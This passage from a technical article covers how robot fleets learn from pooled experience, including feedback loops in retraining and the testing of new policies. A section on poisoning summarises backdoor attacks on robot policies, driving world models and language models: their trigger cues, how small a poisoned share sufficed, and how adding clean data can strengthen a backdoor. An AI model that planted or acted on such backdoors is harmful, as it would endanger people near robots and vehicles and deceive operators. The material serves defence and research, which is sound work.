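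The protection depends on the size of the group. With only two participants, either one can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. The total can also leak information about the group as a whole. Formally limiting what anyone can infer about one recording requires a further measure, such as adding calibrated noise to the updates (*differential privacy*), but too much noise makes the policy worse.

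Secure aggregation also prevents the operator from inspecting individual updates. If one robot has a loose camera, or someone has tampered with its training, its update is hidden in the total. Zhang and colleagues' method would not work with ordinary secure aggregation, because the server has to install each client's adapter separately. One compromise is to reveal totals for small, overlapping groups, so that the operator can identify a faulty robot as the member shared by the groups with bad totals, though smaller groups hide each member's update less well.

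### Why central collection remains common

The results from separate sites give operators one reason to keep collecting recordings. Recordings are also more useful than updates, which work only with the model that produced them. An engineer can watch a recording of a failed episode, correct its label, and use it again two years later to train a completely different network.

Some training methods need the recordings in one place. Collective Experience Learning, for example, has to search the whole fleet's successes, which is difficult if each robot has access only to its own. The federated studies of robot arms described here avoided much of the labeling problem by training on expert demonstrations from people and scripted programs. A home robot that learned from its own attempts would need a success detector in the home, and nobody at the company could check the detector's results against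 the video.

Robots would also have to do the training themselves. Zhang and colleagues measured a peak of 8.3 GiB of graphics memory when training one client's adapter, and the robot needs idle time to do it. In their experiments and those in *Co-VLA*, every client took part in every round, but household robots get switched off, lose their connection and run low on battery.

An operator can use different methods for different parts of its fleet. For example, it could collect recordings from warehouses that have agreed to share them and accept only adapters from private homes. The homes would then benefit from the warehouse data, but the operator would have few recordings from homes to help it find out why a robot failed there.

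## How a deployed policy shapes the data used to retrain it

A robot can record only the situations its own movements lead it into. If a policy always grips mugs by the handle, the fleet's recordings will show thousands of handle grips and almost no rim grips, however many kitchens the robots work in. The next training set therefore depends partly on the current policy, and retraining can strengthen that policy's habits, good or bad. The problem is worse when the whole fleet shares one policy, because no robot has different habits that would supply the missing recordings.

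### How small errors lead a robot off course

Demonstrations show the situations that an expert gets into. After a mistake, the robot may be somewhere the expert never went, where its next movement is more likely to be wrong as well. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Suppose the policy $\pi$ differs from the expert $\pi^*$ in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations the expert meets, and an episode has $T$ steps that each cost between 0 and 1. The expected total cost $J$ then satisfies

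$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

Time spent off course can grow roughly with the square of task length because a longer task has more chances for a first mistake and more steps left afterwards. A four-minute task has about 240 one-second steps. If each step carries a 0.1% chance of a first mistake and the robot never gets back on course, it spends an average of 27 steps off course. Doubling the task length raises this to 99.

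DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues introduced, collects the expert's answers in the situations that the policy gets into. The robot runs the current policy, the expert supplies the right action for every situation reached, and the next policy trains on all the answers so far. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1),$$

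where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the situations visited, $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert then takes over, and $O(1)$ is an amount that does not grow with $T$.

The extra cost grows linearly with $T$ only if $u$ stays small, meaning the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. This is realistic when a robot misplaces a cup but not when it breaks one. In the worst case, $u$ is as large as $T$ and DAgger has no advantage. The proof also requires a bounded, strongly convex training loss, a number of rounds that grows roughly with $uT$, and an expert who labels every situation. Fleet operators usually supply corrections only while they are in control, so the guarantee does not directly cover their data.

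*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that the error of plain imitation can also grow linearly with $T$. For a deterministic expert, the result requires training with the logarithmic loss, a policy that uses the same parameters at every step, and a set of possible policies that includes the expert's. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) showed that the kind of accuracy this proof relies on is unattainable when actions are continuous, as a robot's joint movements are. In some problems, a smooth, deterministic policy makes errors that grow exponentially with $T$, even if small disturbances would die out by themselves.

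Simchowitz and colleagues also found that demonstrations covering a wide enough range of situations limit the growth. In simulation, it helped to issue several movements at a time and to use a diffusion policy, which builds its movements from random noise, like the flow-based policies described earlier. The AGIBOT policy that issues a full second of movement at once already has two of these features.

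### When repeated retraining settles down

DAgger assumes that the expert's answers stay the same while the policy changes. *Performative prediction* is a more general theory of models that change the data they will later be trained on. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that appear when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. Retraining on the latest data gives

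$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss. A *stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data it produces.

Suppose a delivery robot predicts how far people in a corridor will step aside, and drives into that space. People step aside by 0.3 meters plus half the predicted distance. If the first prediction is 0, repeated retraining on the observed distances gives predictions of 0.3, 0.45 and then 0.525 meters, approaching 0.6. If people instead stepped aside by 0.3 meters plus 1.2 times the predicted distance, the predictions would keep growing until people had no more room to move.

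The general condition for convergence is

$$\sigma < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sensitivity, the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$, and smooth, meaning its slope changes at a rate of at most $\beta$. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\sigma\beta/\gamma$. In the corridor, $\gamma = \beta$ for squared error and $\sigma = 0.5$, so the distance halves each time. Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions does not hold.

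Robot policies break the conditions in several ways:

- The training loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly avoids this by describing the data as depending on the network's predictions instead of its weights.
- Small changes in a policy can have sudden effects. A gripper that closes two millimeters further left may miss the handle altogether. Likewise, if a warehouse policy sends every robot down the aisle that was emptier last week, that aisle becomes the crowded one, and retraining sends them all back.
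- The theory requires the same policy to produce the same data whenever it is in use. But grippers wear down, shops change their stock and people get used to robots.

In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved that mixing in data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems. Robot fleets already replay old data to reduce forgetting, and the result gives this practice some theoretical support, although the proof does not cover their policies.

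Retraining can converge on a bad result. In the corridor, the final prediction is perfectly accurate, but the robot makes everyone move twice as far as they would for a robot that predicted no movement. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable points lie close to the best possible model when the loss is strongly convex and the data respond only weakly to the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where these conditions do not hold and retraining settles on the worst model available.

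*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability. A system is locally stable when no change to its policy looks worthwhile in the situations the robot already visits, and globally stable when this also holds in the situations a different policy would reach. A system that randomly picks one of several policies for each episode can always reach local stability, but Mandal constructs a case where no mixture of policies comes close to global stability. A fleet could therefore stop improving even though a much better way of working exists in situations it never reaches.

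### How a useful method disappears

Suppose a policy uses method A for 90% of its episodes and method B for 10%. A succeeds 95% of the time and B 90%. After each round, the operator trains the next policy to imitate only the successful episodes from that round. If $b$ is the share of episodes that use B, the next share is

$$b' = \frac{0.90\,b}{0.90\,b + 0.95\,(1-b)}.$$

Each round multiplies the ratio of B to A by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947.

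| Rounds of retraining | Episodes using B | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 94.5% |
| 10 | 6.1% | 94.7% |
| 20 | 3.6% | 94.8% |
| 40 | 1.3% | 94.9% |

The success rate rises slightly each round, so it gives no sign of a problem even if B would have reached 99% after 1,000 attempts. With 200 episodes a round, the fleet tries B about 260 times in the first 20 rounds and only about 400 times in total, however many rounds follow, which is too few to reveal that B is the better method. In a small fleet, chance can eliminate B sooner. With 20 episodes a round, there is a 12% probability that the first round contains no attempts at B, and a policy trained only on that round has no examples of B to copy.

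The example assumes that imitation reproduces the proportions exactly and that old data play no part. Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, measured narrowing in simulated robots trained by reinforcement learning. In a task called Avoid, which had 24 distinct solutions, the starting policy was reliable at 20 of them and succeeded 94% of the time. After further training with any of four common methods, success rose to between 98% and 100%, but the policies were reliable at an average of only one to six solutions, probably because training favored the shorter routes. Narrowing is not inevitable, since all four methods kept both solutions in an easier task with two possible goals.

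Losing alternative routes matters if the preferred one is blocked, and it may also make later training data less useful. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) found that the variety of a training set correlated strongly with the resulting policy's success, with coefficients of 0.74 to 1.00 across simulated tasks.

Keeping only successes can also remove difficult starting positions. *MESA* (2026), a simulated benchmark, checked this in a dataset made by software that retries a task until it works. The number of examples in each region of the workspace differed from that in an unbiased dataset by at most about 15%. In a fleet, this bias should compound less than the bias towards method A, because customers keep putting mugs in awkward places regardless of the policy.

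Repeated training on a policy's own successes has had mixed results. In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026), the success rate stayed above 98% after a second round on 30 simulated tasks. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a chess-playing robot project, adding the policy's own successful attempts to the demonstrations gave no improvement beyond noise, with either 1,000 or 10,000 recorded attempts. Including the failures did not measurably help either. Neither result shows how many different ways of doing a task the policy kept after retraining.

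### Four more feedback loops

#### Avoided places produce no data

When a model scores a grip too high, the arms try it, drop packages and produce the recordings that correct the mistake. A score that is too low persists because no arm tries the grip. The same applies to a taxi that never takes a difficult left turn. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on predicting the effects of robot actions, states that a policy provides no evidence about the alternatives if it always makes the same choice in a given situation. This is a logical point and doesn't show how often fleets lose useful options. If each taxi had its own policy, some might still take the turn, but a shared policy can rule it out for the whole fleet.

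#### Interventions hide what would have happened

Waymo's early test drives show how many contacts operator takeovers can keep out of the driving data. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles with a trained operator at the wheel and 65,000 without one. The cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects. Waymo also simulated what the software would have done after each takeover if the operator had left it in control, and found another 29 contacts. Five of the eight most severe events occurred only in simulation.

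Treating every takeover as a failure would have been just as misleading, since more than 99.9% of them led to no simulated contact. *MILE* (2025), a method for learning from interventions, models people as stepping in when they *predict* a failure, and many of those predictions will be wrong. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) points out that an intervention that only stops the robot shows that the behavior should end, but not what should replace it.

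Rescues can also make dangerous situations look safe. Wang and colleagues stored human corrections alongside the robot's own movements and gave both the same final success or failure label. If people rescue nine out of ten bad pours, a critic may learn that a badly placed kettle usually leads to a successful pour, which is false when no one is there to step in. The team found that passing values back over long stretches worked less well during live practice, possibly because those stretches mixed human and robot control. *Physical AI* recommends recording both the movement the policy proposed and the one the robot made, and counting a rescued episode as assisted even if the robot finishes it alone.

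#### People change their behavior around robots

Drivers who learn that a robotaxi always gives way may start cutting in front of it. The fleet then records more cutting in, and a policy retrained to expect it may give way even earlier, which encourages the drivers further. In homes, people's adjustments can instead make the data easier. An owner who has seen a robot break a glass puts the glasses away before using it again, so the robot appears to have improved.

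Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on lending, using real credit records but simulated applicants who changed details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score. In driving, people's reactions matter even in a simulation lasting a few seconds. Schwall and colleagues describe a car that slows for a pedestrian before its operator takes over and speeds up again. Replaying the recorded traffic with the car still slowing might show a crash from behind, although the following driver would probably have braked. Waymo therefore added models of human reactions, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls understanding those reactions critical to judging whether a collision would have occurred. The models cover emergency responses but not habits that form over months.

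#### The old model labels the new model's data

If the current network misses one cyclist in ten and also labels the next training set, the new network learns to treat those cyclists as background. Labeling with hindsight or with a larger model reduces this problem, but only for errors the better labeler doesn't make. The EU's AI Act addresses such feedback loops.

Human corrections can contain the old policy too. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, simulated people who nudge a robot instead of taking full control. The recorded action is

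$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{robot}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{person}},$$

so with $\alpha = 0.3$, 70% of the "correction" is the robot's own movement. If the robot turns a cup by 50° and the person wants 30°, the label is 44°. Pathak and Krishna removed one simulated user and retrained on the others' nudges in their original order, but the robot still kept too much of the missing user's habits at strengths from 0.2 to 0.45. When users took over completely, the same procedure removed the influence as well as training noise allowed.

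### Remedies and their limits

An operator can reserve some episodes for methods the policy rarely uses. In the earlier example, using B for 50 more of every 1,000 episodes causes about 2.5 additional failures, and after 200 attempts the operator can estimate B's success rate to within about 4 percentage points. Those failures are acceptable with packages, but an operator can't have a car make a risky turn just to collect data. *SOE* (2025), a method for robot self-improvement, includes safe exploration and a small number of trials among its goals. People can also do the exploring, as in the "play" recordings that Wang and colleagues used.

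Training can also reward variety directly. In the Avoid task, policies trained with a variety bonus from Longhini and colleagues kept about seven to ten reliable solutions. This was an improvement on one to six, but still at most half of the original 20.

Random uploads correct for bias from upload triggers but not for bias from the policy's own choices. If a fleet never uses a particular option, a random sample of its data contains no examples of that option.

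Mixing fixed reference data into training, as Wang and colleagues did with an offline buffer, limits how far the policy drifts. If half the training data in the A and B example came from a fixed set with 10% B, B's share would settle at about 9.5% instead of shrinking towards zero. But the fixed data also limits improvement. If B's success rate rose to 99%, its share would still settle at only about 10.4%.

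Old data can preserve unwanted behavior in the same way. Pathak and Krishna continued training after one user had left, when all the remaining users opposed the route that user preferred. The policy's tendency to take that route fell to 15% of its original strength and stayed there, because training kept reusing the old corrections. Deleting those corrections reduced it to 2%. Reference data therefore need occasional review, though changing them too often would defeat their purpose.

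Weighting recordings by how likely the old policy was to act that way can estimate how a different policy would perform. For a single choice, the estimate from $n$ recordings is

$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s_i)}\,y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. To evaluate a policy that uses A and B equally, each B episode gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each A episode a weight of about 0.56. The expected result is 92.5%, which is correct for these success rates.

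But once B's share has fallen to 3.6%, each B episode has a weight of about 14, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts can dominate the estimate. If B's share falls to zero, no weight can recover the missing information. The weights also multiply over a chain of movements. If the new policy is 10% more likely to make each of 240 recorded movements, that episode gets a weight of more than eight billion. Flow-based policies also don't readily provide the probabilities the formula requires. And the method assumes that the recording includes everything that influenced the action, which is doubtful if an operator took over because of a noise the robot's sensors did not pick up.

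Leaving some robots on the old version gives a direct comparison. If other drivers start cutting in more often around both groups, the new version alone is an unlikely cause. The old group also keeps producing data on methods that the new version may have dropped, along with the rest of the old version's behavior. But the comparison needs about 8,100 episodes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 95% to 94%. Drivers also usually can't tell which version a taxi is running, so what they learn from the new cars changes how they treat the old ones. And if the update fixes a dangerous fault, the operator should not keep robots on the old version just for comparison.

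## Poisoning a fleet through manipulated experience

*Poisoning* means deliberately corrupting training data or model updates so that the trained policy misbehaves. Accidental label errors can do similar damage, but an attacker can choose what to corrupt and adapt to the operator's checks. Fleets are vulnerable because much of their training data comes from places the operator does not control, such as customers' kitchens and public roads.

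### Where false experience can enter

An attacker could interfere at several points in the loop:

- Someone who takes control of a robot can upload records of things that never happened, or change the outcomes of real episodes.
- People can stage a scene in front of a robot whose sensors work properly. The recording is then accurate, but it shows an event that someone arranged.
- A user or remote operator can give false corrections or ratings. Some training methods trust people by design. RECAP, for example, marks every human correction as a good movement.
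- In federated learning, a participant can train on false data or write a harmful update directly, and the operator has no recording to inspect.

Buying recordings adds another risk. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) studies a malicious supplier whose recordings look safe and would train a safe policy if used directly. However, the buyer may feed them to a *world model*, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, to produce extra training data. Small changes in the images then cause the world model to generate corrupted examples. The attack compromised a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but the paper shows only a proof of concept for VLAs. The attacker also needs full access to the world model.

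### General damage and hidden backdoors

Some attacks make a policy worse at everything. A *backdoor* leaves it working normally until a particular cue appears, such as an object or a word. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes both as a choice of changes $\Delta$ to the training data $D$:

$$D' = D \cup \Delta, \qquad |\Delta| \le \epsilon.$$

The attacker can make at most $\epsilon$ changes and keeps $D'$ similar enough to $D$ to pass the operator's data checks. The attacker tries to maximize the policy's errors, either across ordinary situations (a general attack) or in a chosen few (a targeted attack).

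Operators are more likely to notice general damage than a backdoor, because general damage lowers the success rate more. A backdoor whose cue appears in one episode in 100,000 lowers it by only 0.001 percentage points, even if the cue always causes a failure.

### What attacks achieved on robots and driving models

Four studies tested backdoored VLAs on physical robot arms. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) and *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks meant to make the robot fail. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks meant to make it do a different task chosen by the attacker.

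| Study | Arm | Cue | Poisoned share of data | Result when the cue appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | SO-101 | An invented word | 0.9% | Failed all 90 trials |
| Guo and colleagues | SO-101 | The arm's starting position | A subset of the samples | Failed about 90% of the time |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues | Franka | A blue cube and a word | 4% | Did the attacker's task 50% of the time |
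| Huang and colleagues | PiPER | A blue cup | 1% | Did the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its own in 72 |

Bühler and Schutera added just three poisoned episodes to 320 clean ones. Without the cue, an invented word, their robot succeeded about half the time, whether or not the training data contained poison. The word was confusing in itself, since it cut the success rate to 27.8% even without poisoning. When the cue was present, one poisoned episode lowered the rate to 6.7%, and three lowered it to zero.

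Huang and colleagues gave their attacker control of the training procedure as well as the data, which a customer with one robot would not have. For comparison, they ran GoBA, an older attack that mixes poisoned demonstrations into ordinary training. In simulation, with 1% of the data poisoned, GoBA made the robot complete the attacker's task in about 13% of episodes and fail its own task in about 80%. Someone who can only supply data would therefore probably find it much easier to break a robot's behavior than to steer it.

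The attacker in *State Backdoor* most resembles a fleet contributor, changing only the training data and knowing nothing about the victim's model. But someone with physical access, such as a maintenance technician, has to put the arm in the right starting position.

Driving models can have backdoors too. *BadDreamer* (2026) taught a driving world model to leave a delivery rider in a yellow helmet out of its predictions. The attack worked in 92.5% of tests of the world model and in 86.2% of tests that included the planned path. A similar rider in blue triggered the attack in 24.6% of the planned-path tests, and a yellow bicycle did so in 31.4%. Accuracy in ordinary scenes stayed about the same. These figures describe predictions and planned paths, not the behavior of a physical car.

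### How one contributor can reach the whole fleet

The laboratory attackers chose how much of the data to poison. In a fleet, that share depends on how many robots contribute and which recordings the operator selects. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a 96-robot session in which individual robots supplied between 0.5% and 2.3% of the episodes, so one compromised robot could have supplied the 1% that was enough in two of the arm studies without uploading an unusual number of episodes. Operators labeled every episode in that session, so faking episodes would have been difficult. In a fleet of 10,000 robots, an average robot would supply only 0.01%.

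Upload triggers can cancel out much of the protection that comes from size, because they select for unusual events and an attacker can make a staged scene as unusual as they like. In the earlier example of the half-hidden stop signs, the trigger made a rare event about 900 times more common among the uploads than among all clips. If someone had staged those scenes, their share would have risen from 0.001% of all clips to 0.9% of uploads, although they would make up a smaller share of the training set if it also contained other data. But human reviewers are more likely to look at a clip that a trigger has selected, which gives the operator a chance to catch the staged scene.

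If the poisoning works, every machine in the fleet receives the poisoned policy. Someone with one home robot could affect robots in buildings they have never entered, and a backdoor's cue would work on any of them. The poisoned recordings may also stay in the replay data and be used to train later versions of the policy.

### False traffic jams, the nearest real case

There is no publicly documented case of anyone poisoning the learned policy of a real robot or vehicle fleet in this way. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, since a good backdoor is hard to notice and an operator that found one might not announce it.

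The nearest real cases involve traffic maps, which also pool reports from many devices. In February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart holding 99 smartphones through Berlin, according to The New Daily's *Berlin artist uses handcart full of smartphones to trick Google Maps* (2020). Google Maps registered the slow-moving phones as a traffic jam. Weckert said this rerouted cars away from streets that look empty in his video. A Google spokesperson told CNN that the company loved seeing creative uses of Google Maps.

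Weckert staged the scene, but his phones reported their real positions. Researchers have also manipulated Waze, a navigation app, with false data. In *Exploiting Social Navigation*, Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues used many simulated drivers with fake GPS positions to create false traffic jams on Waze and influence its routes. In *Ghost Riders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that even one simulated device could report false congestion and reroute users, because Waze did not check locations strongly enough.

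These attacks changed a live map and did not retrain a driving policy. A false traffic jam should clear soon after the fake reports stop, but a poisoned policy stays faulty until someone replaces it.

### Signatures, contributor limits and their gaps

A robot can sign each recording with a secret key stored in its hardware. The operator can then check which robot made the recording and whether anyone has altered it since. Signing the software sent to robots protects transfers in the other direction. Checking signatures on recordings could have blocked the simulated Waze devices but not the handcart, because its phones were genuine. Liu and Papadimitratos (2026) similarly note in *Poster*, a proposal for protecting federated driving models, that signatures and limits establish where an update came from and how much influence it has, but not whether its sender means well.

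Limiting how much training data each robot can supply makes an attack more expensive. If the limit is 0.1%, an attacker needs at least ten robots to supply 1% of the data, and ten robots cost much more than ten free accounts. The operator should also limit each owner's share, because one customer with a large warehouse could otherwise supply most of the data. However, the limits discard useful recordings from robots that haven't been tampered with but work in unusually difficult places.

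Checking the recordings works best against crude attacks. Bühler and Schutera's poisoned episodes showed a single frozen image while the arm's target position never changed, which a reviewer would easily notice. But the altered recordings that Rathbun and colleagues studied look like normal, safe work. Bühler and Schutera leave open how few poisoned episodes an auditor could detect, especially as datasets become larger and more varied.

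### Averaging that resists extreme updates

In federated learning, the server can combine updates in a way that limits the effect of extreme ones. Suppose nine robots send an update of 1 for some weight in the network and a tenth sends 100. The mean is

$$\frac{9 \times 1 + 100}{10} = 10.9,$$

so one robot has moved the shared policy about ten times as far as the others wanted. The median, the middle value, is 1. A *trimmed mean* drops the highest and lowest values before averaging and also gives 1. A real server would repeat this for each weight.

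Both methods fail if too many robots are malicious. If two of the ten robots send 100, a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end gives $(7 \times 1 + 100)/8 \approx 13.4$. The median is still 1, but it becomes 100 if six robots send that value. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) names this need for an honest majority as the remaining risk in its own outlier-resistant averaging.

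Attackers can also send values that don't look extreme. Suppose seven honest robots send 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, and three attackers each send 1.6. No value lies outside the honest range, but the median rises from 1 to 1.3. The mean rises only from 1 to 1.18, so the median, supposedly the safer method, moves further here. Liu and Papadimitratos warn of this kind of collusion, in which several vehicles split one harmful change into updates that each look harmless.

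Now suppose that all ten robots are honest, and the tenth sends 100 because it is the only one that works on an icy loading ramp. The numbers are the same as in the first example, so the median discards this robot's update as it did the attack. *ForgeVLA* (2026) notes that tasks, robot bodies and workplaces vary widely between participants, which makes honest updates diverge. A looser filter would keep more of them but also make attacks easier. Losing rare experience is a serious drawback for fleet learning, because such experience is much of the reason to pool data.

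Liu and Papadimitratos propose testing how each update changes the model's predictions in hidden driving scenarios. The ramp robot's update might pass such a test even though its numbers are unusual. They have published a design and an evaluation plan but no results, and they list the risk of rejecting rare but safety-critical vehicles as an open question. Their method also requires access to each individual update, which secure aggregation prevents.

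### Does clean data dilute the poison?

The evidence on whether enough clean data can offset a few poisoned recordings is mixed, and it comes mostly from language models. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents compromised models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters about equally, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. For a different attack, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* found that success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000.

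Adding clean data can make a poisoning attack more effective, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) with small language models and a network that reads handwritten digits. For the digit network, they put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all 7. The training data also included correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. After training, the network misread 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 ordinary, correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%, while adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

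Their explanation is that the poisoned images alone do not show whether the label 7 goes with the patch or with the shapes of 0 to 4. The clean images rule out the shapes, so the network learns to rely on the patch. The backdoor almost always worked on patched images of 0 to 4, with or without the clean images, but adding them made it spread to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

In one of the language-model experiments, the hidden behavior was answering in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael. With 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the model never did this. With 100,000 clean examples added, it did so 72% of the time. Clarke and colleagues describe the pattern with a simple formula for the strength $L$ of the hidden behavior when the cue appears:

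$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data from the same task. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how hard it is for training to link the behavior to the task and to the cue, respectively. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises the strength to 76%, while adding unrelated clean data leaves it at 3%.

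A fleet's ordinary recordings often show the same task without the cue, which is the kind of clean data that strengthened the effect most. Nobody has shown that robot policies respond this way, and clean data weakened the poison in some earlier language-model studies that Clarke and colleagues review. In their own experiments, very large amounts of clean data also weakened the effect once an average training batch contained less than one poisoned example. The closest driving result is in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), where the cue was two cars passing at once. At first, a single passing car also triggered the backdoor. Adding correct examples of similar traffic limited the backdoor to the real cue, which would make it harder to discover by accident.

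An operator that suspects one site's recordings therefore cannot show that they are safe by training a test policy on them alone. Adding clean data afterwards may not help much either. In simulation, Huang and colleagues' backdoor completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of episodes, and in 73.4% after 5,000 further training steps on clean data. A more thorough repair is to delete the poisoned recordings and retrain from a policy that never used them. Even if signed records failed to prevent the attack, they let the operator find everything that a compromised robot supplied.

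## Testing a new policy before release

Retraining can change a policy's behavior even in situations it already handled well, so the operator has to check the retrained policy for new mistakes as well as for the intended fixes. Testing usually starts with recordings, which are cheap and put nobody at risk, and ends with supervised trials on real machines.

### A better average can hide new mistakes

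Suppose the current version of a picking policy succeeds on 920 of 1,000 test packages, and two candidates each succeed on 950.

| Result on the same package | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right, candidate right | 900 | 870 |
| Old version right, candidate wrong | 20 | 50 |
| Old version wrong, candidate right | 50 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 0 |

A case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is a *negative flip*. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the *negative flip rate* as the share of all cases that flip this way, which is 20/1,000 = 2% for A and 50/1,000 = 5% for B. The *compatibility score*, from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, is the share of the old version's successes that the new version keeps:

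$$C = \frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version gets right}}.$$

A scores 900/920 = 97.8% and B scores 870/920 = 94.6%. Both candidates have the same average, but every one of B's failures is new. (Some papers use another denominator. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide negative flips by the old version's successes, which would give 2.2% and 5.4% here.)

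Negative flips are common even when nothing important has changed. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of the images. Bansal and colleagues retrained six classifiers on 5,000 examples instead of 200. All six improved, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76.

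A robot can succeed and then fail from the same starting position, even when its policy hasn't changed. If a policy fails at random 5% of the time, comparing two runs of it gives a negative flip rate (success on the first run, failure on the second) of 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%. Testers therefore need to repeat each scene several times, or at least run the old version twice to see how many flips come from chance.

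### Replay and shadow mode

In a replay test, engineers feed recordings to the candidate policy and compare its outputs with the labels or with what the machine did. This works well for checking whether a network still detects a half-hidden stop sign. Because the old and new versions get identical images, engineers can easily count negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Recordings of old failures are worth keeping as a permanent test, because later training can bring back a fixed fault.

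Replay is much weaker as a test of actions. If the candidate moves the gripper a centimeter further left than the old policy did, the next recorded image still shows the gripper in its old place, and the recording still ends with the cup in the air. It can't show whether the new grip would have held. Engineers can measure how far the candidate's movements differ from the recorded ones, but a two-millimeter difference may decide whether a plug goes in and hardly matter when the arm is crossing an empty table.

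Shadow mode also helps find training data, but its advantage as a test is that the candidate runs on the real machine with live input. This can reveal that the candidate runs too slowly on the onboard computer or misinterprets images from a newer camera. But the old policy still controls the car. If the candidate would have merged while the car waited, the log records the disagreement but not whether the other driver would have made room. The candidate also never reaches the situations its own choices would lead to, so the test can miss small errors that build up from one decision to the next.

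### Simulation in which the world reacts

In a reactive simulation, the scene responds to the candidate policy's actions, so a bad merge can cause a crash without hurting anyone. Engineers can start both versions from the same position thousands of times and create scenes too dangerous to stage in the real world. The results depend on how the simulator models physics and people's behavior. For example, cutting in will look safe if every simulated driver brakes for the car that does it.

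*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five VLAs on nine tabletop tasks, comparing 11,800 episodes in three simulators with 1,115 on real arms. The average correlation between simulated and real success was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM, where 1 means the scores fall on a rising straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Each average combines correlations calculated across only five policies, and with so few data points, a single correlation of 0.79 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.98.

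The simulators also differed in what they made difficult. On the real arms, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changed layouts. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena changed layouts hurt most, so a team relying on it might have collected the wrong data. Lightly training the policies on simulator data raised REALM's average correlation to 0.88, but an operator who did this would be testing a different policy from the one it plans to release.

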